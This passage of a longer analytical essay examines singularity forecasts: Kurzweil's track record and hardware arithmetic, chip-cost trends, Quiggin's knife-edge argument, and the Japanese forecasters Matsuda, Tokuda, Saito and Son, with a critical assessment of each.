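Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which adds that some independent estimates were much lower. Letters from Prometheus recounts two reviews by LessWrong volunteers, who checked predictions that he had made in 1999:

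| Predictions for | Reviewed in | Number | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2012 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2019 | 2020 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The remaining predictions were mostly too vague to judge. A score of 42 percent is better than it may sound, because many of the claims were specific and far from obvious in 1999. Kurzweil expected, for example, that people would buy most books, music and films without any physical object changing hands. Many of the predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020. He tends to be right about the direction of technology and too optimistic about its speed. The science writer Sam Kean took a similar view of the 2024 book in *We Are the Borg*, writing that many of the predictions could indeed happen, "someday".

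This record is a reason to expect 2045 to be too early as well, though not a strong one. The reviewers scored hundreds of claims about products and habits, while the singularity is a single claim about a much larger change. The record is most useful as a test of Kurzweil's method, because accuracy fell by almost half when the horizon doubled from ten years to twenty, and his 2005 prediction of the singularity looked forty years ahead.

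Kurzweil's predictions were least accurate about the economy. If technology in general had accelerated as his law requires, output should have accelerated too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that US growth from 2002 to 2024 stayed on its old trend. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Letters from Prometheus found that US productivity rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in 2024. He had argued earlier that everything important would eventually become information technology and then improve at the same pace. That may still happen, but so far his law describes computing and a few related fields much better than technology as a whole.

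### Whether chips have kept pace

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, calculated that the performance buyers received per dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49 percent a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The trend is uncertain because it covers only three years and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An earlier Epoch AI study of graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI runs on, found a doubling time of about two and a half years. For the models used in machine learning it was about two years, so all three doubling times are more than twice as long as nine months.

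The table redoes Kurzweil's calculation with these numbers. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought AI chips capable of nearly 9 × 10^13 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The table assumes that this computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. It keeps Kurzweil's budget of a trillion dollars a year and his estimate of 10^16 operations per second for a human brain.

| Milestone | Operations per second needed for $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | Date on the current trend |
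|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys one human brain | 10^16 | 2020 | 2037 |
| A year's computers equal all human brains | 10^17 | early 2030s | 2043 |
| A year's computers equal a billion times all human brains | 10^26 | mid-2040s | 2094 |

Across Epoch AI's range for the doubling time, the last date falls between 2082 and 2118. Counting operations at 8-bit precision brings each date forward by less than two years. An estimate of 10^14 for the brain would bring the last date forward to about 2083. Even then, the trend would have to continue for almost six more decades.

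Kurzweil could reply that such a projection makes the mistake he has always warned about, because it extends one method of computing when a faster one will replace it. Something like this did happen with graphics processors. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that these processors outpaced Moore's law. The speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025.

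The same data show why switching to a new method did not make growth accelerate as it does on Kurzweil's curve, although it kept growth exponential, as he expected. The price of a chip doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar rose more slowly than performance. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the chip, took more than three years to double, so an increasing share of the chip's advertised speed may go unused while it waits for data.

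Higher spending has made up for part of the shortfall. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter rose about tenfold from the last quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, as each dollar bought 2.6 times as much computing and buyers spent nearly four times as much. Sales in 2025 came to about $196 billion, so Kurzweil's figure of a trillion dollars a year by 2030 no longer looks extravagant.

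The compute used to train leading language models has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the increase at about five times a year, a doubling every five months. This is much faster than any fall in the price of computing that Kurzweil assumed, but it depends on growth in training time and spending that cannot last. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Developers can use more chips instead, if they can pay for them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its spending in 2025. If that spending tripled every year for another nine years, it would reach nearly a quadrillion dollars a year, several times the output of the world economy.

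### Whether he picked the milestones to fit

Kurzweil's account of accelerating evolution depends on the events he chose, which include the first cells, the appearance of many animal body plans in the Cambrian period, stone tools, the wheel and the World Wide Web. Such a list will show acceleration almost automatically, because people remember recent events in more detail and divide them more finely. Someone writing in 2001 would naturally give the web its own entry while treating thousands of years of improvements to stone tools as one step.

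Kurzweil's 2005 book plots fifteen lists of key events, most compiled by other people, and they show the same pattern. This clears him of choosing events to suit his thesis, but the bias remains because everyone who compiled a list was also looking back from the present. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that debates about whether AI will transform society rest largely on subjective disagreements about the history of technology, which is a fair description of the dispute over these lists.

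The computer charts are less open to this criticism, since prices and speeds are matters of record. Kurzweil still chose the 49 machines, which he described as "famous", and a machine often becomes famous by being unusually fast for its price. He also changed the type of calculation he counted. From 2000 onwards, his curve assumes the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. This one-off change equals about six years of progress on his curve. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to a similar practice in "Huang's law", a claim about the progress of Nvidia's chips named after the company's head. The law mixes 16-bit calculations with less precise 4-bit ones, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found it to be. Chipmakers cannot keep reducing the number of bits, so these gains will eventually stop.

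The best test of a curve fitted to a selected sample is later data. A formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines predicts about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. Letters from Prometheus found that the real figure was about 100 times lower, according to Kurzweil's own later data. The later data fit an exponential trend but not the acceleration on which the date of 2045 depends.

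### Whether more computing brings more intelligence

Kurzweil's ratio compares calculations, and a billion times as many calculations need not mean a billion times as much intelligence. A computer with the capacity of a brain also needs suitable software to be intelligent. Kurzweil accepted this for human-level AI, but in the 2045 calculation he went directly from 10^35 calculations per second to intelligence "one billion times more powerful". One of his arguments for this step was that machines share knowledge instantly. People must each learn French separately, whereas one computer can pass on what it has learned to all the others. This is a real advantage, but we cannot infer from it how much ability a given amount of computing produces.

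In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running language models on standard tests. Much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models, so developers get more ability from more computing, at a growing cost. However, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Chip performance per dollar improved by only about 1.5 times a year, so most of the fall must have had other causes, including algorithmic progress.

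This helps to explain how the 2029 forecast can look reasonable even though the hardware forecast behind it has failed. In 2005 Kurzweil expected a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000 by 2020. It still cost about a hundred times that at the end of 2025, yet AI has advanced a great deal. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recalled that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Kurzweil noted in 2024 that some forecasters now predicted earlier dates than he did, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

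If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, which many observers dismissed when he first gave it. But its arrival would not vindicate his calculation, because the most important causes would be better methods and huge budgets. It would therefore be little evidence for a singularity in 2045. If AI can do the research that improves AI, a singularity could come well before the computers made in one year can together perform 10^35 calculations per second. It might also never come, however many chips people build. Kurzweil's hardware figures are no longer a reason to prefer 2045 to a year a decade earlier or several decades later.

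### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *The Singularity has been postponed*, published in October, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) reprinted his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*, reviving an argument about how cheap computing affects the rest of the economy. He thinks the book anticipated nearly all of the recent claims about AI. In the subtitle, he jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The joke fits other forecasters better than Kurzweil, because his date has not changed since 2005 and is now 19 years away.

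Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, took only the appeal to Moore's law seriously. He complained that progress outside computing had become very slow, noting that the book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather's books would have taken by steamship. He saw two possible outcomes if computing became a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. People might do mostly the same things with computers at almost no cost, in which case computing would stop contributing to growth. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they had in communications, where he put the rate of technical progress at 70 percent a year from around 1990. A few years of growth at that rate across the economy would make most existing economic calculations irrelevant.

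Whether computing's share of the economy grows or shrinks as its price falls depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If the price halves and use more than doubles, total spending on computing rises and its share of the economy grows; if use less than doubles, the share shrinks. Only an elasticity very close to one keeps economic growth at its familiar rate of about 3 percent, and Quiggin called this condition a knife-edge.

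Quiggin suggested that the elasticity might stay near one because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the amount of computing. He mislabelled these problems as "polynomial". When a reader pointed out that an exponential fall in computing costs would easily outpace polynomial growth in computing requirements, Quiggin agreed that he "must have been half-asleep". The argument works for problems whose computing requirements grow exponentially.

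This objection to Kurzweil is better than the usual one about the size of atoms, because it would hold even if chips improved forever. Kurzweil could still be right, however. In 2005 Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he thought even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

Buyers have been spending far more on AI chips as computing gets cheaper, which looks like an elasticity well above one. But much of that spending is a bet on future revenue. Quiggin (2026) reprinted the review again in November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, and asked whether demand would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In that case, most of the money invested in data centres would be lost, but "no one can tell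 for sure".

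## Takuya Matsuda and the "2045 problem" in Japan

Takuya Matsuda, an astrophysicist and professor emeritus at Kobe University, made Kurzweil's date for the singularity widely known in Japan. He adopted both of Kurzweil's years, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, without making his own calculation. He considered the matter urgent because he believed that industrial civilisation was running out of resources and that Japan was falling behind in AI. At least one leading developer now expects human-level AI close to 2029. The 2045 date depends on Kurzweil's arithmetic, although Matsuda set a much lower threshold for the singularity than Kurzweil did. When Japanese computer scientists debated the forecast in January 2015, one of them objected that laws and institutions do not change exponentially. This is a good reason to doubt that people will merge with machines by 2045, but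 a weaker reason to expect that superintelligence will be delayed.

### How 2045 became a "problem"

Kurzweil's ideas were available in Japan before Matsuda took them up. A translation of *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2007 as *The Birth of the Post-Human*, and the broadcaster NHK had made a programme with Kurzweil.

Matsuda's two-page article for Osaka's science museum in 2012 did not mention 2045. He began with the limits of the Earth, which he thought could not support nine or ten billion people if China and India lived as Japan and the West do. He then introduced Kurzweil as an extreme optimist who expected computers to pass the Turing test by the mid-2020s. In Matsuda's account of Kurzweil's forecast, people linked to computers would have over a trillion times the intelligence of all humanity today by the middle of the century. Kurzweil's own calculation for 2045 gives a ratio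 of a billion. Matsuda was more worried about military robots. The United States was researching drones that would refuel themselves, stay in the air for months on nuclear power and decide when to fire. If such machines rebelled, he wrote, people would be unable to resist them.

The year became famous through his 2013 book, *The 2045 Problem: The Day Computers Surpass Humankind*, which used films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* to explain the singularity. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report in an advertising company's magazine, credits the book with popularising the phrase "2045 problem". The reporter doubted that many people would have reacted to the number 2045 two years earlier. In September 2015, more than 600 people attended a singularity conference in Tokyo at which Matsuda spoke. The phrase recalls the "year 2000 problem", a fault in how computers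 handled dates, and makes the forecast sound like a fixed deadline, although Kurzweil chose 2045 by picking a threshold on a curve.

### Transformation or collapse

Matsuda made his fullest argument based on resources in a 2014 paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. He wrote that humanity owes its prosperity to fossil fuels and minerals, which will run short within decades. He called a sustainable society based on renewable energy a pipe dream, because the universe and human society are both dynamic systems and cannot stay in a steady state, so civilisation must either flourish or perish. He predicted that by the end of the century people will have either fallen back into a second Stone Age or crossed the singularity and become "transcendent" humans. He added that humanity might also die out completely.

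Being "dynamic" does not rule out a steady state, because a system can be in constant motion and still be stable overall. The Sun burns hydrogen all the time, yet its output has barely changed in recorded history. A society that lived on sunlight and recycled its metals could likewise keep changing without needing more resources each year. Whether people can build such a society depends on engineering and politics, and Matsuda gave no figures to show that they can't.

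The argument also would not support the date even if its premises were true. A singularity might be the only thing that can save industrial civilisation and still not happen. A shortage of energy and materials would also make it harder to build chips and run data centres. The argument explains why Matsuda hoped for a singularity and wanted Japan to work towards one, but he based his prediction of one around 2045 on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

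### Amplified people before conscious machines

Matsuda distinguished weak AI from strong AI, which is conscious, and followed Kurzweil in expecting strong AI around 2029, though he warned readers not to take the year too literally. Until then, he thought, people would connect themselves to weak AI, a form of the "intelligence amplification" that Vinge had considered easier than building an AI from scratch. Matsuda expected smart glasses or contact lenses to display information in front of the wearer's eyes, along with a virtual secretary, and he called 2014 the first year of wearable computing. He argued that combining people and computers would be very powerful, because computers were far better than people at calculation and memory but poor at recognising patterns and at intuition. In chess, for example, he said that teams of people and computers beat either alone.

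Events have only partly followed this order. People use AI to extend their abilities, but mostly through ordinary phones and computers. The division of labour behind his argument has also weakened, because AI has become very good at recognising patterns. He was more accurate about Samantha, the talking AI companion in the film *Her*. He thought such an AI would be well within reach in fifteen years, and language models could hold conversations like hers after about ten.

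Masahiko Tsukamoto, who edited the 2015 special issue, wanted amplification for a different reason. In NIRA's 2015 interviews he said that AI was close to overtaking people and might somehow become malicious. He therefore proposed developing it through wearable devices, under the control of the wearer's brain, so that people would become more intelligent along with it. Tsukamoto had worn a computer every day since 2001. His proposal would work best while the human still contributed something. Once the AI could do better alone, a company or army that stopped using the slower human would gain an advantage, and Vinge's argument from competition suggests that some would do so.

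Matsuda's emphasis on consciousness was the weakest part of his account. In 2014 he treated the Turing test as a test of consciousness, although it only measures whether a machine can converse like a person. Good's argument doesn't require a conscious machine, since a system can design its successor whether or not it feels anything. Matsuda later accepted this, saying at the panel discussion with Inoue and colleagues in December 2017 that general AI without consciousness could bring about the singularity. This made his forecast easier to test, because researchers can measure what a machine does much more easily than what it feels.

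### A Japanese AI with Japanese values

Matsuda expected developers to raise a strong AI like a child. It would start with no knowledge, as he imagined the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* had done, and would experience the world through a robotic or virtual body. Its factual knowledge would be much the same whoever built it, but its sense of beauty, emotions and values would depend on who raised it, because these have no absolute standard and children form their values in conversation with their parents. He argued that an AI educated by Westerners would therefore have Christian values, and one educated by Chinese people would see China as the centre of the world. Either would put Japan at a disadvantage, so he thought Japan might need its own strong AI with *Yamato-damashii*, the "Japanese spirit".

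Matsuda's general point still holds. Developers now use people's judgements of a model's answers to train its behaviour, so it matters whose judgements they use. But nationality only roughly predicts the resulting behaviour. Engineers in the same country disagree about values, and a Japanese company that trained its model mostly on English text might give it many of the attitudes in that text. Matsuda also separated facts from values too sharply, since developers choose which texts a model learns from and which sources it should trust.

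Matsuda soon turned from values to national power. In a column for University Journal, a Japanese newspaper about higher education, he estimated that large American companies spent about a trillion yen a year on superintelligence. He put the ratio of spending by those companies, Western governments and Japan at 1,000 to 100 to 1. Even with the budget requested by Japan's education ministry, he wrote, the companies would still outspend Japan 100 to 1. He argued that countries that succeeded in the Industrial Revolution became rich, and that those that miss the singularity will become developing countries. By 2017 he was saying, on the same panel with Inoue and colleagues, that a nation with a monopoly on the "master algorithm" of the human cortex would dominate the world. He rejected a ban on general AI because the United States and China would continue developing it.

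Matsuda was right about who would lead, since American and Chinese companies build the strongest models of 2026. His conclusion about developing countries is much less certain. Japan industrialised about a century after Britain and still became rich, because it could import machines and learn from the countries ahead of it. Developing countries could catch up in AI the same way if takeoff lasts decades, but they may not have time if it lasts months and the leader keeps its methods secret. Matsuda's warning depends on a fast takeoff, which he did not show to be likely.

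### Whether Matsuda moved his date

Matsuda's dates and definitions varied between 2012 and 2017:

| Date | Human-level AI | Singularity | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | by the mid-2020s | mid-century | People linked to computers become superhuman |
| 2014 | about 2029 | about 2045 | Computers far surpass human ability |
| January 2015 | no date | about 2045 | AI surpasses the intellectual ability of all humanity |
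| September 2015 | by 2029 | 2045 | Superintelligence surpasses all humanity combined |
| December 2017 | no date | no date, but human immortality by 2045 | AI that need not be conscious changes the world |

Some Japanese websites say that Matsuda now expects the singularity much earlier. An explainer on Slack's Japanese blog calls him a leading proponent of a date around 2030. It gives no source, date or reasons for the claim, and no statement by Matsuda has been found to confirm it. The same explainer also gives about 2030 for the "pre-singularity", the chip designer Motoaki Saito's term for an earlier upheaval, so the writer may have confused the two forecasts. For now, 2045 is the only date for the singularity that can safely be attributed to Matsuda.

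In *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence*, his contribution to the special issue, Matsuda (2015) defined the singularity as the moment when AI's ability exceeds that of all people combined. Kurzweil's threshold was a billion times higher, and he projected that the computers built in a single year would match all human brains in the early 2030s. Combining Matsuda's definition with Kurzweil's projection therefore puts the singularity more than a decade before 2045.

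But chips have improved more slowly than that, which puts the match in about 2043. Matsuda's date is therefore almost right, though partly by luck and for a reason he did not give. The agreement concerns computing power, not intelligence.

Matsuda's date for human-level AI no longer looks extreme. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI around 2030 and considers 2029 possible. Matsuda had mentioned him on the 2017 panel as an example of the exceptional talent that companies were competing for. Hassabis bases his confidence on AI agents and the industry's technical progress. If Hassabis is right, the date Matsuda relayed will have been a good one, but resource shortages and chip prices will have had little to do with it.

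### Thirty years to go

The Information Processing Society of Japan marked the thirty years remaining until 2045 with a special issue of its magazine in January 2015. Tsukamoto brought together fourteen contributors, including himself, philosophers and science fiction writers. In his introduction he quoted Kurzweil's calculation without defending it. He argued that the date deserved attention because many people now alive would live to see it, the effects would be almost unbelievably large, and information technology would be directly responsible for them. Western governments and companies were investing in the idea, while Japan spent almost nothing on it and left it out of its long-term science strategy. He complained that the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* had made the singularity somewhat better known in Japan without getting people to take it seriously.

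This argument rests on the size of the stakes, like John Quiggin's view that even a small chance of extremely rapid growth was worth planning for. It is a good case for holding a debate, and it holds even though Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed. But it gives no reason to think 2045 more likely than 2035 or 2080, and it would support some preparation even if the chance of a singularity this century were only a few percent.

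Masayuki Hiroguchi, a consultant at Ricoh's Japanese sales company, was far more certain. In *The Business Impact of the Singularity*, Hiroguchi (2015) said the singularity was certain to come because the United States and Europe were racing towards it. He urged his fellow members to put contributing to it ahead of everything else, whatever the state of their companies. India had trailed Britain for nearly 300 years after losing the race to industrialise, he wrote, and a loser in humanity's last revolution would never get another chance. The comparison leaves out British rule over India, and a race towards the singularity shows only that those taking part believe it can be reached.

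Hiroguchi listed automatic programming among the uses of superintelligence. He also thought it might take on unsolved problems in mathematics because, unlike the computers of 2015, it could work out for itself how to approach a problem. By 2026 AI was writing programs and solving long-standing mathematical problems. Hiroguchi had also suggested that companies and even nation states might not survive the singularity, but both still exist. Machines can evidently do some of what people in 2015 associated with superintelligence without the social upheaval they expected with it.

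### "Nothing changes"

Yukio-Pegio Gunji of Waseda University questioned whether being overtaken by computers would matter. In *Singularity: Nothing Changes*, Gunji (2015) wrote that people fear a defeat by computers because they assume that everything can be ranked on a single scale of value. When two people eat grilled saury, an autumn fish, each has a particular experience of the taste, and neither is better than the other. Nobody will stop eating saury because a computer can taste it for them. He argued that competition requires things that can be compared and replaced, and that a person's experience cannot be compared or replaced.

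Gunji supported this with a theory of the brain. In Bayesian inference, a system starts with a hypothesis and revises it to fit new data, like a climber who finds the way up a mountain by feeling the slope underfoot. When the brain has to compare two successive stimuli, the mountain has several peaks, and the climber may get stuck on a low one. Gunji thought the brain escapes by bringing in an alternative interpretation and rebuilding its starting hypothesis to fit. Nothing determines which alternative it must choose, so any program that imitates the process is only one possible model of it. He concluded that such a program is a metaphor for a person's judgement and can never replace it, and that people therefore will not live forever by uploading their minds.

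The conclusion goes further than the theory supports. If many different programs could imitate a judgement, it may be impossible to tell which one is correct, but this does not show that none of them is. Gunji's point about experience is stronger and does not depend on the theory. It gives people a reason not to feel worthless beside a more capable machine, much as Yasuo Deguchi's idea of shared inability does. But it has no bearing on whether AI can improve itself, because designing a better AI requires useful results, not the human experience of producing them. Gunji accepted that machines would intrude on society and change daily life on the surface, but employers also compare results, and the change may not feel superficial to someone who loses a job to a machine.

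### Whether slow laws delay the singularity

Hideyuki Tokuda, a computer scientist at Keio University and vice-president of the society, raised the objection most relevant to the date. In *Issues Surrounding the Singularity*, Tokuda (2015) accepted that technology had progressed exponentially but doubted that laws and institutions would keep up. But when Tokuda interviewed him for NHK, Kurzweil said that progress would not slow down, and he wrote "Accelerating" on a card he was asked to sign afterward.

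Tokuda gave the example of a robot on a public road. Engineers could already build robots that moved by themselves and walked on two legs. But in 2014 Japan's Road Traffic Act allowed "vehicles" on the road, so anyone running a robot there had to make it a vehicle by fitting brake lights and indicators. The Italian town of Peccioli had given robots their own lane for a trial, but Japan permitted such trials only in very limited areas. Self-driving cars raised further questions about who could operate them, how insurance would cover accidents and who would certify the software. People would not accept such machines without trials on real streets, and the rules for those trials were late.

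In this example, the robot already exists, and the law restricts its use by keeping it off the road. AI research, however, is an internal operation for a company. An AI that designs a better AI can do most of its work in the company's data centre, where the Road Traffic Act does not apply. NIRA's *The Near Future Transformed by the Rapid Evolution of Digital Technology* draws a similar distinction. It treats law and ethics as reasons why nobody can say when AI might surpass people, but finds forecasts easier for companies' internal operations, where these restraints are easier to manage and technical progress has a more direct effect.

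Tokuda may be right that legislators cannot keep pace with engineers, but their slowness may do nothing to postpone superintelligence. Slow lawmaking held back robots, which had to stay off Japanese roads until someone changed the rules. It can help AI inventors, however, because their research could go ahead unless someone passed a rule to stop it.

Institutions affect invention indirectly. Developers fund research with money from customers and investors, and both sources would shrink if the law prevented people from using the results. Data centres, power stations and chip factories need permits. Robots and self-driving cars learn from real-world experience, so a ban on trials slows their development as well as their sale. These delays matter most if an intelligence explosion needs AI to speed up chip production as well as software. If better software is enough, a developer that already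 has the chips could avoid many of the delays.

Tokuda's evidence is also stronger for Japan than for society in general. Peccioli found a way to let robots use its streets, and a singularity could begin wherever the rules were most favourable. Even in Japan, people under enough pressure may act before the law changes. By Tokuda's account, companies and rescuers combined data on live maps after the 2011 earthquake without waiting for changes to the privacy law, which helped them find survivors and supply shelters. Legislators had still not written an exception for such emergencies when he wrote, more than three years later.

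The objection is much stronger against Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which people merge with machines. Tokuda pointed out that earlier computing had developed outside the body, whereas Kurzweil expected the next advances to happen inside it. Devices in the brain would need clinical trials, approval and willing patients. A superintelligence might design the devices in a week, but doctors would still need years to learn whether they were safe in the long term. Society would then have to decide whether a digital copy of a person counts as that person. Kurzweil told him that losing his body would not trouble him. Tokuda doubted that a mind without a body could recognise itself as human, and did not expect society to accept such beings easily.

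If invention outpaces law in this way, very capable AI will exist for a time with few rules for its use. Tokuda wanted Japan to start designing new institutions early, working backwards from the society it hoped to have. His advice becomes more urgent if superintelligence is not delayed as he expected, because legislators will then have less time.

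## Motoaki Saito and Masayoshi Son: forecasts from computer chips

Matsuda wanted Japan to build the hardware for the singularity. Dentsu-ho reported that at the 2015 conference in Tokyo, he said Motoaki Saito would make the machine and asked young people to write the software. Saito, the founder of the supercomputer maker PEZY Computing, predicted that very fast computers would transform society well before 2045. Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment group SoftBank, compared chips with the brain and forecast a chip with an IQ of 10,000 by 2047. Both men stood to gain if others believed their forecasts. Chips have improved more slowly than either man expected. The first officially ranked exascale supercomputer arrived in 2022, two to four years later than Saito predicted, and the social changes he predicted have not followed. Son now expects superintelligence by 2028, but he no longer bases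 the date on chips and seems to mean something much more modest by the word.

### From exascale machines to free energy

Saito began as a radiologist and had spent twenty years developing hardware by the time of the conference. His 2014 book, *The Impact of Exascale*, is about supercomputers that do 10^18 operations a second, a hundred times as many as Japan's K computer. He expected them to bring about a "pre-singularity" within about ten years of their arrival. Energy and the necessities of life would be free, nobody would need to work, and people would no longer age. This social upheaval would not require a machine more intelligent than people, and Saito expected the singularity itself to come later.

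Saito's slides for a March 2017 symposium explain how the machines would do it. Engineers would simulate a complete fusion reactor repeatedly, improving the design each time. Biologists, who could already analyse genes, would move on to proteins and then to the whole metabolism. Saito stressed that an exascale machine could do more complex calculations as well as faster ones, which mattered because a mouse's brain running 100 times faster would still have a mouse's intelligence. He also thought engineers would need each generation of supercomputer to develop the next, which is the feedback loop in Kurzweil's law.

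By 2016 Saito had added AI to the plan. An AI engine a thousand times faster than those available then would find patterns in nature and society and turn them into hypotheses, which an exascale machine would test in simulation. Most of the hypotheses would fail, but the rest would together form theories that no person could have constructed. He planned to start this process in 2019. He now thought the pre-singularity quite possible by 2025 and expected the singularity by 2030, fifteen years before Kurzweil's date.

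A simulation can only test a design against known laws. Physicists have good equations for the hot gas in a fusion reactor, but they know less about how the walls will hold up after years of bombardment by neutrons. Biologists' understanding of ageing has far larger gaps, and filling them takes experiments on cells, animals and people. Saito even hoped that his loop would one day confirm a unified theory of the forces of nature. A simulation cannot do that, because it computes what follows from a theory whether or not the theory is true. He also moved too quickly from fusion to free energy. Solar power has a price even though sunlight is free, because somebody has to make the panels and maintain the grid.

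### A doubling every year

According to Dentsu-ho, Saito told the conference that performance had risen a trillionfold between the first microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, and 2011. At this pace, he said, the gain would reach 1,126 trillionfold by 2021. He evidently calculated these figures by assuming one doubling a year, rather than taking them from measurements, since 40 doublings give a gain of about 1.1 trillionfold and 50 give about 1,126 trillionfold.

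Real processors fall far short of this. The 4004 carried out about 90,000 instructions a second. A chip a trillion times as fast would have done 9 × 10^16 a second in 2011, more than eight times as many as the K computer did that year with over 80,000 processors. Saito's own PEZY-SC chip of 2014 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, about 17 million times as many as the 4004. Each operation did more, since the chip worked on 64-bit numbers instead of 4-bit ones. Even if each one counts as 5,000 of the 4004's instructions, the gain is about a hundred times smaller than yearly doubling would give by 2014.

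Seishiro Tsuruho, an adviser to a Japanese government IT agency, made the more usual calculation in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). If the computing performance available at a given price doubles every 18 months, as in one version of Moore's law, it rises a hundredfold in ten years and 10 billionfold in fifty. Saito's figure for the same fifty years is more than 110,000 times larger.

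The chips made by Saito's company, PEZY, did not follow his curve either. The PEZY-SC2 of 2017 reached 4.1 × 10^12 operations a second, which meant that speed had doubled about every two years. He planned for the SC4 to reach 52.5 × 10^12 in 2020, which would have required doubling the speed every ten months.

### When exascale arrived

Saito had some reason to be confident. PEZY had built two supercomputers in eleven months. Tsuruho pointed out that the K computer had taken more than five years and over 100 billion yen. PEZY's machines also held the top three places in the 2015 Green500, which ranks supercomputers by operations per watt. Electricity was one of the main obstacles to exascale computing, so this efficiency made PEZY a plausible candidate to get there first.

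In 2015 Saito offered to build an exascale machine by 2020 if he got enough funding. In his 2017 slides, he called it technically possible in 2018. By the figures in those slides, the machine would have needed about 244,000 SC2 chips and 67 megawatts of power. The planned SC3 would have cut this to about 46,000 chips and 25 megawatts, so the 2018 date depended on a chip that PEZY had not yet made.

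The slides also listed 100 petaflops, or 10^17 operations a second, as possible in 2017. PEZY's best machine that year, Gyoukou, was the fourth fastest in the world. Michael Feldman (2017), writing for the organisation that ranks supercomputers, put its speed at 19.4 petaflops, about a fiftieth of exascale. That December, Tokyo prosecutors arrested Saito on suspicion of defrauding a government institution of ¥431 million in subsidies (The Japan Times, 2017), which interrupted the programme.

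Others reached exascale later than he had forecast. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reached it in May 2022. Two Chinese machines reportedly reached it in 2021, but their operators never submitted official results. Fugaku, Japan's successor to the K computer, reached less than half of exascale in 2020. The date of 2018 is right only if less precise calculations count, because Summit, an earlier Oak Ridge machine, passed 10^18 of those a second that year. Between the K computer and Frontier, the speed of the top machine doubled about every 19 months.

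Saito's engineering forecast was off by two years, which is not a bad result, and a forecaster who had relied on yearly doubling for longer would have done much worse. The pre-singularity he predicted for 2025 has not arrived. Exascale machines have been running for more than four years, but people still pay for energy, go to work and grow old. His original allowance of ten years after exascale would run until 2032, but nothing so far suggests that a lack of raw computing speed was what prevented free energy. His idea of having AI make proposals and computers check them has worked best in mathematics, where checking a proof needs no laboratory.

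### Son's count of brain cells

In SoftBank's *Next 30-Year Vision*, which he presented to shareholders in 2010, Son argued that a transistor is either on or off and that brain cells have "exactly the same mechanism". He put the number of cells in the human cerebrum at about 30 billion and used Moore's law to predict that a single chip would have more transistors than that in 2018. Son said he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier and got the same answer. But according to Dentsu-ho, the idea of the singularity strongly influenced the vision, so his forecast is not independent of Kurzweil's.

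Son's date for the crossing was about right. Nvidia's largest processor had 21 billion transistors in 2017 and 54 billion in 2020. His longer forecast looks unlikely to hold. His slides in SoftBank (2015) go from 3 billion transistors in 2010 to 30 billion in 2018 and 3 quadrillion in 2040. The count doubles about every 29 months up to 2018 and every 16 months after that, and Son gives no reason in the slides for the speed-up. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024, which joins two chips in one package, has 208 billion transistors. If the count keeps doubling at the average rate since 2010, it will reach about 26 trillion in 2040, less than a hundredth of Son's figure, and 3 quadrillion around 2056.

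Sabin, in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*, pointed out that scientists estimate the human brain has 86 billion neurons, well above Son's figure of 30 billion. Son said he wasn't worried about the exact number, and he was right not to be, because using 86 billion delays the crossing by less than four years.

The main problem with comparing the number of neurons and transistors is that they do different jobs. A neuron combines signals from a thousand or more other cells, gives some of them more weight than others, and changes those weights as it learns. The rate and timing of its own signals also matter. A single transistor does none of this, but it can switch billions of times a second, whereas a neuron fires a few hundred times a second at most. Counting parts ignores both the neuron's complexity, which favors the brain, and the transistor's speed, which favors the chip. Kurzweil's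 estimate of the brain's speed was crude, but he at least multiplied the number of neurons by their connections and firing rate.

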